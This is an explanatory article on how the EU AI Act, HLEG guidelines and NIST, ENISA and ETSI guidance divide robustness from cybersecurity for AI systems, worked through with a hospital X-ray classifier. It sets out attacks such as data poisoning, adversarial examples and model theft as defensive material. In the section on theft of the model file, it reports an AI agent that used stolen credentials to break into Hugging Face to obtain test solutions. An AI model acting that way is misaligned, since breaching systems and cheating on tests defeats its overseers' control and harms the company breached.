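# Robustness and cybersecurity requirements for AI systems: what they share and where they differ

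## What do robustness and cybersecurity requirements ask of an AI system?

Lawmakers and standards bodies expect an artificial intelligence (AI) system to have robustness and cybersecurity before people depend on it. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs or conditions change. Cybersecurity is the protection of systems and data against loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers both, together with accuracy. Robustness and cybersecurity overlap because an attacker can change a system's inputs.

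Robustness is less clearly defined than cybersecurity. Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2022) cite a 1990 engineering standard in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* that defines robustness as the degree to which a system operates correctly under exceptional inputs or stressful conditions. They found no formal definition in writing on trustworthy AI, where the term seemed to combine reliability, safety, security and fault tolerance.

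One such blend is the requirement for technical robustness and safety, the second of seven in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines are non-binding and come from an independent panel that the European Commission set up in June 2018. The requirement has four components: resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. The first two resemble what a security team already does for any computer system, while the last two mostly do not. Judging how far the resemblance goes requires some knowledge of how an AI system works and what security teams mean by security.

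### How a model is trained, and what surrounds it

Suppose a hospital buys a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to flag chest X-rays that show a certain lung disease. The disease is present in 1% of the X-rays the hospital takes.

At the core of the product is a machine-learning model. To a computer an X-ray is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point, and the model is a long calculation that turns the grid into a single score between 0 and 1. The calculation contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. At the outset they are close to random and the scores are worthless. The vendor's engineers then train the model on many thousands of old X-rays that radiologists have already labelled as diseased or clear. For each batch of images the training program computes the scores, measures how far they lie from the labels, and works out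 how the error would change if each parameter went up a little. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the error rises as that one parameter rises. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, until the error stops falling by much. Nobody writes down what the disease looks like. What the model can do depends on its parameters, which depend on which X-rays were in the training set and how carefully the radiologists labelled them. A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular line, but a fault in this model may have no such line.

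To find out whether training worked, the vendor tests the finished model on labelled images held back from training. In its December 2018 draft of the guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on AI warned that images of the same person must not end up in both the training set and the test set, because that would make the test worthless. A model can do well on a patient whose ribs and old scars were in its training data but do badly on a new patient.

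Once the hospital starts using the classifier, its parameters usually stay fixed. The classifier runs the same calculation on each new X-ray to produce a score, and the software shows the radiologist a flag if the score is above a threshold.

The model is only one part of what the hospital has bought. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found the border between "model" and "system" ambiguous across much of that literature, and proposed usable definitions for present-day neural networks. A model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that ties these to any other components. They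 decide whether an element belongs to the model by checking whether the system needs it to produce an output, whether training sets its value, and whether it usually stays fixed afterwards. By these criteria, the classifier's parameters are part of the model, while the threshold is part of the system because a person chooses it. A patient's X-ray is part of neither because it is data that passes through the system.

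The rest of the hospital's system includes the data pipeline that carries images from the scanner and resizes them, the viewer on the radiologist's screen, the archive and the servers. It is less settled whether the system also includes people. The 2019 framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, allowed for humans as the parts of a system that take in information and act on the result. Sun and colleagues trace the OECD's wording through most later definitions. Any account of safety should include the radiologist, who is generally the fallback when the classifier fails.

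The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* read the cybersecurity requirement of the then-proposed law as applying to the AI system as a whole. A hospital whose model cannot withstand a certain kind of doctored image may therefore still address this weakness by keeping such images out of the archive. A system with an unprotected login page is insecure even if its model is excellent.

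### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists describe their work in terms of three goals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines these goals in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, which was written for government computing in general, not specifically for AI.

Confidentiality means that only people authorised to see information can see it. A receptionist who opens a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity breaches confidentiality. Integrity means that information is protected from being improperly changed or destroyed. A former employee who logs in and changes the blood group on a patient's record breaches integrity. Availability means that people can reliably get and use information when they need it. When criminals encrypt a clinic's appointment book and demand a ransom, the clinic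 loses availability, even if no entry is wrong or has leaked.

Integrity in this sense is narrower than in everyday use. It means that nobody has improperly changed the information, not that the information was correct to begin with. If a nurse mistypes a blood group and nobody touches the record again, a security audit will find no tampering, even though the record is wrong. Much of the difficulty with AI systems starts from this difference between unaltered and correct information.

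Writers also differ on whether cybersecurity covers only harm caused by an adversary. The course text *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection* defines it as protecting computer systems from deliberate interference by external actors. Flammini and colleagues place computer security within the older engineering field of dependability, as the part that deals with availability, integrity and confidentiality, and with failures that are mostly human-made and malicious. Defining cybersecurity by those three goals makes it somewhat broader. A burst pipe above the hospital's server room can make its systems unavailable without an attack, and the same back-ups help the hospital recover from either a burst pipe or a ransomware attack.

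The three goals also apply fairly well to attacks on AI, with some additions. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) summarises NIST's 2025 classification, which sorts these attacks partly by what the attacker is after: availability, integrity, privacy, misuse, or a way in through the supply chain. Availability and integrity are two of the original three goals, and privacy is close to the third, confidentiality. Misuse fits less easily, since a person can misuse a system that is running exactly as its owner set it up.

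### The four components

The expert group based the requirement on preventing harm. In a passage reproduced in PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, the group asks developers to take a preventive approach to risk, so that systems reliably behave as intended and cause as little unintended harm as possible. The requirement is much wider than security because a system can cause harm without being attacked.

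Under "resilience to attack and security", the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks developers to protect AI systems, like all software, against weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. The group distinguishes attacks on the data, on the model, and on the underlying hardware and software. An attack may change the system's decisions or shut it down. The group also asks developers to anticipate unintended uses and malicious abuse, and to take steps against both. Most of this guidance would also suit ordinary software, such as a payroll system. The exceptions are the references to the model and to data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to change how the resulting model behaves.

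The component on a fallback plan and general safety covers what happens when something goes wrong. A fallback plan takes over when an AI system cannot be relied on. In the group's two examples, the system may switch from a statistical procedure to fixed rules, or it may ask for a human operator before continuing. General safety is the broader requirement that the system should do what it is supposed to do without harming living beings or the environment, with precautions that increase with the size of the risk. The hospital's fallback plan could simply be to send every X-ray to a radiologist in order of arrival, as the department did before it bought the classifier. That takes longer, so the hospital has to plan the staffing in advance.

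The group defines accuracy as a system's ability to make correct judgements, whether in classifying information or in making predictions, recommendations or decisions. Where occasional errors are unavoidable, it wants the system to indicate how likely they are. It considers high accuracy especially important where the system directly affects human lives. A year later, in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), the group cautioned that accuracy is only one measure of performance and may not be the most suitable. It suggested that developers also monitor false positives and false negatives, which for the hospital are healthy patients flagged and sick patients missed.

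The last component covers two ideas that are easily confused, reliability and reproducibility. Under the guidelines, a reliable system works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations. For the hospital, this means the classifier must work with portable scanners as well as fixed ones, and for children as well as adults. An AI experiment is reproducible if it shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions. A reproducible classifier can still be wrong, since it may give the same X-ray the same mistaken score every time. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wants reproducibility because scientists and policymakers cannot otherwise describe accurately what an AI system does. The group's 2018 draft was more open about the obstacles, which included the complexity and opacity of many systems, their non-determinism (the same input can give different outputs) and their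 sensitivity to training conditions.

This grouping has changed between documents. The draft had ten requirements, with robustness and safety listed separately. After more than 500 comments, the final version four months later had seven, with those two combined into one. In the 2020 checklist, the group rearranged the contents of that requirement into security, safety, accuracy, and a fourth heading that put fallback plans together with reliability and reproducibility. Fallback plans, which had been grouped with general safety in 2019, had therefore moved within about fifteen months. The umbrella heading has lasted better, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) still puts resilience, fallback and accuracy under it. Because the groupings change, it is better to consider each criterion separately and not infer much from its heading in any one document.

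### Four failures at the hospital

Official guidance already treats some of this as ordinary security work and some of it as new. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, publishes one guide on cybersecurity and another on robustness. The cybersecurity guide's technical references include ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security in any organisation, whether or not it uses AI. The robustness guide instead emphasises a draft European standard on accuracy and robustness written for AI. The four components suggest roughly this division, with attack resilience on one side and accuracy on the other. The division is less clear in a radiology department, as four things that could go wrong with the classifier show.

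A thief copies files from the hospital's server, including patients' X-rays and perhaps the model's parameters. This is a loss of confidentiality, and the hospital's security team knows to restrict access to the files, encrypt them, and log who opens each one. These measures change little when one of the files is a model.

Next, an attacker alters an X-ray so that the classifier passes a diseased lung as clear. If the attacker broke into the archive and changed a stored image, the hospital has a familiar integrity problem, and access controls and routine checks for altered files both help. But the image might instead have been altered before it reached the hospital, at an outside clinic authorized to send it, and too slightly for a radiologist to notice. In that case, nobody has broken into the hospital's system, and a check for altered files will only confirm that the X-ray hasn't changed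 since it arrived. The attacker is exploiting the model's response to small changes in brightness, which passwords don't protect.

In the third case the server goes down and the hospital loses availability, which a second server or a tested back-up will restore. A fallback plan in the expert group's sense also has to cover cases where the classifier is unreliable but its server is running normally. If the hospital installs a new scanner whose images differ from those in the training set, scores will keep arriving on time, but some of them may be nonsense. Someone has to notice this and hand the work back to the radiologists, and an alarm that only checks whether the server is responding will not detect the problem. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wrote in 2023 that such systems need AI-specific security practices in addition to existing ones.

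In the last case, the classifier misreads a normal image, and a healthy patient gets a flag, a worrying phone call and a further scan she did not need. Nobody stole, altered or blocked access to anything, so all three goals of cybersecurity are met and that day's security log is clean, but the system has failed on accuracy. Security work still has some relevance here because, although most wrong readings are the ordinary errors of an imperfect model, the same flag could also come from a model whose training labels somebody tampered with a year earlier. The hospital cannot tell which from one flag. To find out, it would need to know exactly which version of the model produced the score and which data it was trained on. An investigator of a break-in would ask for the same records, and so would a scientist trying to reproduce the result.

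## How do the law and other frameworks divide robustness from cybersecurity?

Article 15 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, the category with the strictest requirements. Regulated products such as medical devices can fall into that category, so the hospital's X-ray classifier very probably would. The duties in Article 15 fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, which here is the vendor. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system, and its duties are elsewhere in the Act.

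### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. The Act does not define any of these three terms or "lifecycle". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that a lifecycle might run from first design to decommissioning, or might mean only the period when the system is in use. Consistency is also vague. Machine-learning researchers often measure it by variance, which is how far a score strays from its average over time. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of diseased X-rays every month, while a rival product catches 99% in half the months and 81% in the others. Both average 90%, but only the first is consistent.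 The Act sets no limit on how much variation a provider may allow.

Paragraph 2 gives the Commission the task of encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not name cybersecurity. Here the lawmakers paired robustness with accuracy, and there is a technical reason for doing so, because researchers usually calculate the one from the other:

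robustness gap = accuracy on ordinary test images − accuracy on changed test images

A smaller gap means a more robust model. The gap is calculated by the same subtraction whether the changed images come from a different scanner or from an attacker, so it does not by itself explain why cybersecurity is missing from paragraph 2. Nolte and colleagues also warn that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another, so a provider that is free to choose the metric can choose a flattering one.

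Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act, shows that Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. If the vendor knows that portable scanners lower the classifier's accuracy, the hospital should find that in the instructions.

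Paragraph 4 sets out the robustness requirement. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. These can include redundancy, such as "backup or fail-safe plans".

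The last part of paragraph 4 concerns systems that keep learning after they are sold. Providers must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A version of the classifier that kept learning from the hospital's confirmed diagnoses could create such a loop. Patients it flagged would have further scans, while most of those it cleared would go home. The diseased patients it missed would then enter the new training data as healthy, which would reinforce the classifier's errors.

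The hospital's actual classifier has fixed parameters, so this rule does not directly apply to it. But a fixed model can also affect its later inputs, for instance if local doctors begin to trust it and refer patients with milder symptoms. Nolte and colleagues argue that paragraph 1 may still require providers to address such loops, since they can lower accuracy.

Paragraph 5 sets the cybersecurity requirement: systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities, which come from the model or its data, should address data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components that a provider builds on), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err), confidentiality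 attacks and "model flaws".

That last item differs from the others because a flaw is not an attack. Nolte and colleagues found no established counterpart in machine-learning research and propose reading it as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. Some such limit seems necessary, because otherwise the inaccuracy of a classifier that was simply poor at spotting disease would count as a model flaw and so as a cybersecurity matter.

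Under a test proposed in the same paper, a vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the model with a program that follows rules written by people would remove it. An unprotected login page would remain after the replacement, so it is an ordinary vulnerability. A tendency to change the diagnosis when someone slightly alters the brightness of a few points in an image would normally disappear with the model.

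### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first substantial amendment to the Act, changed when Article 15 applies and to whom, but left its wording alone. All five paragraphs are unchanged in Osborne Clarke's copy.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) identifies a delay as the most significant change. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. No regulator can yet enforce Article 15 against the X-ray vendor, so for now interpretations have to rest on the text and its drafting history.

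A new provision, Article 2(13), also allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for regulated products where the law on those products already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The laws concerned include the EU's medical device regulation, so the vendor may eventually have to meet part of Article 15's requirements under medical device law alone. The European Parliament and Council require that no such limit lower the overall level of protection.

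### How resilience to attack changed headings

In the April 2019 guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, "robust" had a broad meaning. Trustworthy AI was to be lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness had a social side as well as a technical one. Resilience to attack came two levels down, within the requirement for technical robustness and safety, so a system that was hacked failed on robustness.

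According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI still listed resilience to attack under "robustness and accuracy". The 2021 proposal for the AI Act was the first official document to treat accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately, and it assigned resilience to attack to cybersecurity. They do not give a reason for the move, but they name the EU's wider cybersecurity agenda as one of the purposes behind Article 15, which may be part of the explanation.

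They also remark that the 2019 requirement covers resilience to attack but "does not mention cybersecurity". The word is absent, at least from the passage that sets out the requirement, which is headed "resilience to attack and security". But that passage is about protecting systems from adversaries, and the trial checklist at the back of the same guidelines mentions cyber-attacks. The expert group's revised checklist of July 2020 included a question to developers about whether their system had a cybersecurity certificate. The vocabulary was therefore already changing before the Commission made its proposal, and the 2021 text gave a new heading to a duty that the 2019 guidelines already contained.

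The older usage remains in Recital 27, one of the introductory paragraphs in which EU lawmakers explain their reasons. Recitals are not binding, but the EU's Court of Justice gives them considerable weight. Recital 27 puts resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance under "technical robustness", while Article 15(5) puts nearly the same words under cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues regard the discrepancy as a leftover from drafting. The recital explicitly refers to the expert group's 2019 guidelines, so it is better evidence of what the group meant than of what Article 15 means. Where the recital and the article conflict, a provider should follow the article.

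Machine-learning researchers still use "robustness" for both concepts. They call it "adversarial robustness" when a model holds up against deliberately altered inputs, and "non-adversarial robustness" when it holds up against inputs that merely differ from the training data. Nolte and colleagues propose that adversarial robustness corresponds to cybersecurity in paragraph 5, and non-adversarial robustness to robustness in paragraph 4. A vendor's engineer who reports good "robustness results" may therefore have evidence for either requirement, and the compliance officer has to ask which.

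### Intent as the dividing line

That translation rests on how Nolte and colleagues read the law. In their reading, both paragraphs protect consistent performance, but robustness deals with unintentional causes of failure and cybersecurity with intentional ones. For example, paragraph 4 applies if a new scanner produces darker images and the classifier starts missing disease. If somebody darkens the images to make it miss disease, paragraph 5 applies, even if the two sets of images are identical.

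The text supports this reading fairly well. An "attempt" is deliberate, while "errors, faults or inconsistencies" occur without anyone wanting them. However, the paper quotes paragraph 5 as referring to "malicious" third parties, where the official word is "unauthorised". A security researcher who probes the classifier without permission in order to warn the hospital means no harm, but paragraph 5 covers her because she acts deliberately and without authority. Deliberate action is therefore a better dividing line than intent to harm.

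Nolte and colleagues themselves object that the line conflicts with existing EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019, the EU's general law on cybersecurity certification, defines cybersecurity as "the activities necessary to protect network and information systems", their users and other people affected by cyber threats. It defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt such systems or otherwise harm them or their users, which includes accidents. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the AI Act "artificially splits" this concept of cybersecurity by assigning the unintentional part to robustness.

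The conflict is real, but it can be overstated. If the Cybersecurity Act's definition applied literally in Article 15, even the hospital's new scanner might be a cyber threat, since it is a circumstance that harms the users of an information system. Paragraph 4 would then add almost nothing, and lawmakers who wrote a separate paragraph on robustness presumably meant it to add something. A milder way to reconcile the two laws is to read "cybersecurity" in paragraph 1 in its usual wide sense and paragraph 5 as spelling out the part that involves an adversary. A burst pipe above the server room would then concern both robustness and cybersecurity. The vendor and the hospital would have to prepare for it anyway, so the overlap adds little work. It causes more trouble when a certificate issued under the wide definition serves as proof of compliance with the narrow one, as Article 42(2) of the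 AI Act allows.

### Two differences in what providers owe

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", whereas paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness duty in paragraph 4 is stricter. They reason that unintentional causes are primarily within the provider's control and attacks are less so, which justifies asking more of the provider on robustness.

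This explanation does not fit paragraph 4 well. The paragraph also covers faults in the system's environment, particularly those that come from interaction with people and other systems. The provider does not choose which scanner the hospital buys next year or how a technician positions a patient. It does fully control some protections against attack, such as who can edit the training labels. Both paragraphs include some matters that the provider controls and some that it does not.

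A better reason, from the same paper, is that attackers adapt. A scanner's quirks stay the same however much the vendor improves the classifier, but a person looking for a way in will study the latest defence and try to get around it. The paper uses this to explain why nobody can expect a complex model to resist every attack, and the same reasoning would also justify a more modest standard for cybersecurity.

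The two standards may not differ much. "As resilient as possible" could be read as a concession to what is feasible, and "resilient" as a fixed requirement. But even on the reading by Nolte and colleagues, a provider works out the required level of robustness from the system's purpose and the current state of the art, balances it against the other requirements, and may leave an acceptable residual risk. They describe much the same process for cybersecurity. The balancing matters in practice because some researchers have found that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary test data, though others believe a model can have both. If the trade-off is real for chest X-rays, a vendor that pursued robustness regardless of accuracy would sell the hospital a classifier that missed more disease in ordinary use.

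The second difference concerns organisational measures, such as staff training, approval procedures and clear lines of responsibility. Paragraph 4 requires them for robustness, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. This is odd, since much security work is organisational. Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection regulation and NIS 2, its directive on the security of networks and information systems, both expressly require technical and organisational measures. They leave open whether providers have an implicit duty to take organisational measures for cybersecurity too. They think the omission matters less because deployers must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, which include the security measures.

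That puts the organisational work on the hospital, which cannot supervise the vendor's staff. But the vendor has its own duty under Article 17, which is missing from the paper's argument. In the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, every provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system that ensures compliance with the whole regulation, and must document it in written policies, procedures and instructions. The system must cover data management and set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A vendor that let any employee alter the training labels would find it hard to show that it had such a system. Paragraph 5 therefore leaves a smaller gap than its wording suggests.

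### General-purpose models under Article 55

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform tasks beyond those they were trained for. Article 55 applies only to those that pose systemic risk, meaning risk from very high capabilities with a significant impact on, for example, public health or security. The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Nolte and colleagues, providers of these models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses.

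Article 55 contains no explicit robustness requirement, so the provider of even the largest general-purpose model has no legal duty to make it resilient to noisy or unfamiliar data. The authors found no official reason for this, but suggest that it may be a result of difficult negotiations, since general-purpose models were not in the first draft and were added while the Act was already under discussion. The omission matters less once a company builds such a model into a high-risk system, because Article 15 then applies to that system. If the X-ray vendor had built its classifier on a general-purpose model, it would still owe the hospital a robust product, but the model's supplier would have no matching duty.

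Intent also matters less here than in Article 15. Recital 115, which explains the cybersecurity duty for these models, includes "accidental model leakage" among the threats. The lawmakers therefore treated an engineer's mistaken upload of a model's parameters to a public website as a cybersecurity problem, even though it involves no attack.

It is also unclear whether "adequate" protection in Article 55 is a lower standard than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. In English, "adequate" faintly suggests a minimum. But Nolte and colleagues note that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use a single word for both, which suggests that the lawmakers intended no difference.

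### Divisions outside the AI Act

Other bodies draw the boundary differently. ENISA's 2023 report on AI standards distinguishes two senses of AI cybersecurity. The narrow, traditional sense is protection against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system's components, data and processes. The broad sense adds features of trustworthy AI, including data quality, human oversight, robustness, accuracy and traceability. The report mainly uses the narrow sense, but not strictly, because the added features also help against attackers. Human oversight, for example, can let a radiologist notice that a classifier has begun to behave strangely, whether the cause is a new scanner or an intruder.

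NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in the same year. It groups the characteristics of trustworthy AI by the quality a system should have, with little regard to whether someone causes a problem on purpose. Accuracy and robustness belong to "valid and reliable", which NIST treats as the foundation for the other characteristics. "Secure and resilient" is a separate heading, and its typical concerns include adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data. NIST defines resilience as the ability to withstand unexpected adverse events, whether or not an attacker causes them, and return to normal working afterwards.

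Applied to the hospital, the three schemes give these results:

| What goes wrong | AI Act, Article 15 | ENISA's narrow sense | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone doctors an X-ray to fool the classifier | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Secure and resilient |
| A burst pipe shuts down the server | Robustness, on the intent reading | Outside | Secure and resilient |
| A new scanner produces unfamiliar images | Robustness | Outside | Valid and reliable |
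| The classifier misreads a normal image | Accuracy | Outside | Valid and reliable |

In ENISA's broad sense, all four rows would count as cybersecurity. This suits a hospital that wants one team to monitor its data quality, since the same checks can reveal both sloppy labelling and tampering. But it also makes the security team answerable for whether the classifier reads lungs correctly, which the team cannot judge. The narrow sense avoids this problem and lets the team work from the security standards it already knows. Someone else then has to take responsibility for the new scanner, and a hospital buying its first AI system may not have anyone in that role.

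NIST's arrangement suits people who test systems, because they can measure how far accuracy falls on unfamiliar images without first establishing whether anyone is to blame. It also groups recovery from a flood with recovery from a ransomware attack, as most security departments would expect. Its robustness and resilience headings overlap, though. A new scanner is a change of circumstances, which tests robustness, and it could also be an unexpected change in the system's environment, which NIST covers under resilience.

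The AI Act distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity by intent, which helps providers plan because they can list likely accidents and likely attackers separately. The distinction is harder to apply after a failure, when the hospital may have a wrong result and not know whether someone caused it deliberately.

The schemes differ least on cases specific to machine learning. A vendor might run one test with images from an unfamiliar scanner and another in which its engineers search for the smallest change to an image that reverses a diagnosis. Under both the AI Act and the NIST framework, the first test is evidence of robustness and the second is evidence of security. The schemes differ most on the burst pipe, a failure that hospital IT departments knew how to handle long before they used machine learning.

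## Which threats to AI systems do ordinary security controls already cover?

Conventional cybersecurity, meaning security practice not specific to AI, already covers a good part of what attack resilience requires. ENISA's report *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023) argues that AI is in essence software, so measures that protect software can also protect AI. The argument concerns cybersecurity in the report's narrow sense.

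The argument holds only if someone explains how the general measures apply. The report's example is data poisoning. Existing software quality standards cover data manipulation, which includes poisoning, but they don't use the word "poisoning", so an engineer looking for protection against it may not realise that she already has some. ENISA's *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the report, states a little more cautiously that software measures "could be" applicable to AI.

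The general standards they consider most relevant are ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, and ISO/IEC 27002, a catalogue of controls to choose from. Both address confidentiality, integrity and availability. But ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for organisations, and deciding which measures a particular system needs takes a separate analysis of that system. For example, a hospital can be certified without anyone having checked who can overwrite the parameters of its X-ray classifier.

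Bezombes and colleagues also list the main AI-specific attacks under the three security goals. The first three columns below follow their list, and the last adds the ordinary controls relevant to each attack.

| Goal | Attack | How it works | Ordinary controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Oracle attack | Someone sends chosen inputs and learns about the model or its training data from the outputs | Logins and rate limits slow it down |
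| Confidentiality | Model disclosure | The parameters leak, through human error or a poorly secured third party | Access control, encryption and supplier checks stop most of it |
| Integrity | Evasion | Small changes to an input cause a large change in the output | Few, beyond limiting who can submit inputs |
| Integrity | Poisoning | Someone alters the data or the model to change its behaviour | Change control and provenance records stop some of it |
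| Availability | Denial of service | Inputs in the wrong format, or designed to take very long to process, tie up the system | Input checks, rate limits and time limits stop most of it |

According to a footnote to their list, attacks unrelated to AI could do even more harm. For the hospital, ransomware on the classifier's server is probably more likely than anything in the table.

### Guidance written since 2023

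NIST and the European standards body ETSI have since begun to publish the missing guidance, which allows a rough test of the argument.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) goes through NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework one outcome at a time and notes where AI calls for something extra. For nine of the framework's 22 outcomes on protective safeguards, the advice on securing AI systems is only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. These nine include authenticating users, controlling physical access, patching software, and protecting data in storage and in transit. The other 13, which include permissions, configuration, logging and back-ups, come with advice specific to AI. That count overstates how much is new, because much of the advice extends a familiar control. For logging, it amounts to recording some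 additional settings, such as detection thresholds.

The profile is still a preliminary draft. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a presidential order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

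NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt its large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system. The most relevant to the hospital is an outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026). In it, NIST assumes that an organisation has already put in place the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems. Of the outline's 11 sample controls, five are in that baseline and six come from elsewhere in the catalogue. NIST kept the wording of all 11 requirements but added explanations of how each control applies to AI and, for vulnerability scanning, suggested when to scan.

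This is almost exactly what Bezombes and colleagues predicted, though an unfinished outline is weak evidence. NIST asked reviewers whether AI needs controls that the catalogue lacks, and it may yet add some. Also, neither of NIST's two examples, predicting when machines will need repair and screening job applicants, is medical. A hospital might reasonably rate a diagnostic system above moderate impact, since a missed disease can kill. NIST planned to publish a full draft by mid-2026, but in October its renamed project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still offered the January outline.

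ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, became a European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models, and it assigns duties to "developers", such as the X-ray vendor, and to "system operators", such as the hospital.

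Many provisions of the ETSI standard would suit any software company, such as keeping an inventory, restricting access, logging what happens, and publishing a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The differences are mostly in what these provisions cover. For example, the inventory has to include models and datasets as well as servers. The standard is therefore more consistent with ENISA's argument than ETSI's announcement suggests, which described AI as a distinct challenge that traditional software had not posed (ETSI, 2026).

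Following EN 304 223 does not appear to give a presumption of complying with the AI Act, as following a harmonised standard would. Its Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), links it to no EU directive or regulation, which suggests it is not harmonised. A separate draft, prEN 18282, is intended to provide that presumption.

### Theft of the model file

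The classifier's parameters are stored in a file, and a thief who copies it has most of what the vendor sells. The thief can also test doctored X-rays on the copy until one works, without the hospital seeing any of the attempts. Similarly, NIST argues for guarding against such leaks because knowledge of a model helps attackers design better attacks.

Access control helps prevent the theft by limiting who can open the file. The usual rule, least privilege, gives each user only the permissions their job requires. NIST applies this rule to software as well as people, and suggests separate identities for the programs that train, run and monitor a model. At the hospital, the program that scores X-rays needs to read the parameter file but never to change it. If the program has read-only access, an intruder who takes it over can't use its permissions to replace the model.

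More sensitive model files need stricter access controls, and Megas and colleagues suggest treating a model as no less sensitive than its training data. A model trained on patients' X-rays would then need the same protection as the X-rays. This rule is cautious, since the model file contains no images, but attackers can sometimes recover information about training data from a model.

Encryption protects a model's parameters if someone steals a disk or intercepts a download. It does much less on a running server, which has to decrypt the parameters to calculate a score. An intruder with administrator rights can copy them at that point. This may be why Megas and colleagues consider standard practice enough for data in storage and in transit but give AI-specific advice for data in use.

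Network restrictions provide another barrier if a password fails. In July 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to find solutions to a test. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, it used stolen cloud credentials to get deep into the company's systems. It got into a small internal database with five datasets. It never reached the main production database, because a standard control limited connections to approved network addresses.

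None of these measures prevents someone from learning about the model through its outputs. A person with a valid login can submit X-rays, collect the scores and train an imitation without accessing the model's file.

### Tampered models and components

The hospital receives its classifier, and every update, from the vendor. An attacker who replaced the parameters in transit could install a model that misses disease. Ordinary software has the same problem, and the usual solution is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole contents of a file. If even one parameter changes, so does the hash. The vendor publishes the hash, and the hospital checks that it matches the one it computes from the file it received.

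ETSI requires developers to release hashes for any model components they make available to others. If a vendor publishes only a hash, an attacker who controls the vendor's website can replace the file and the hash together. A digital signature lets the hospital detect this. The vendor signs the hash with a secret key, and the hospital checks the signature with a matching public key that it obtained earlier.

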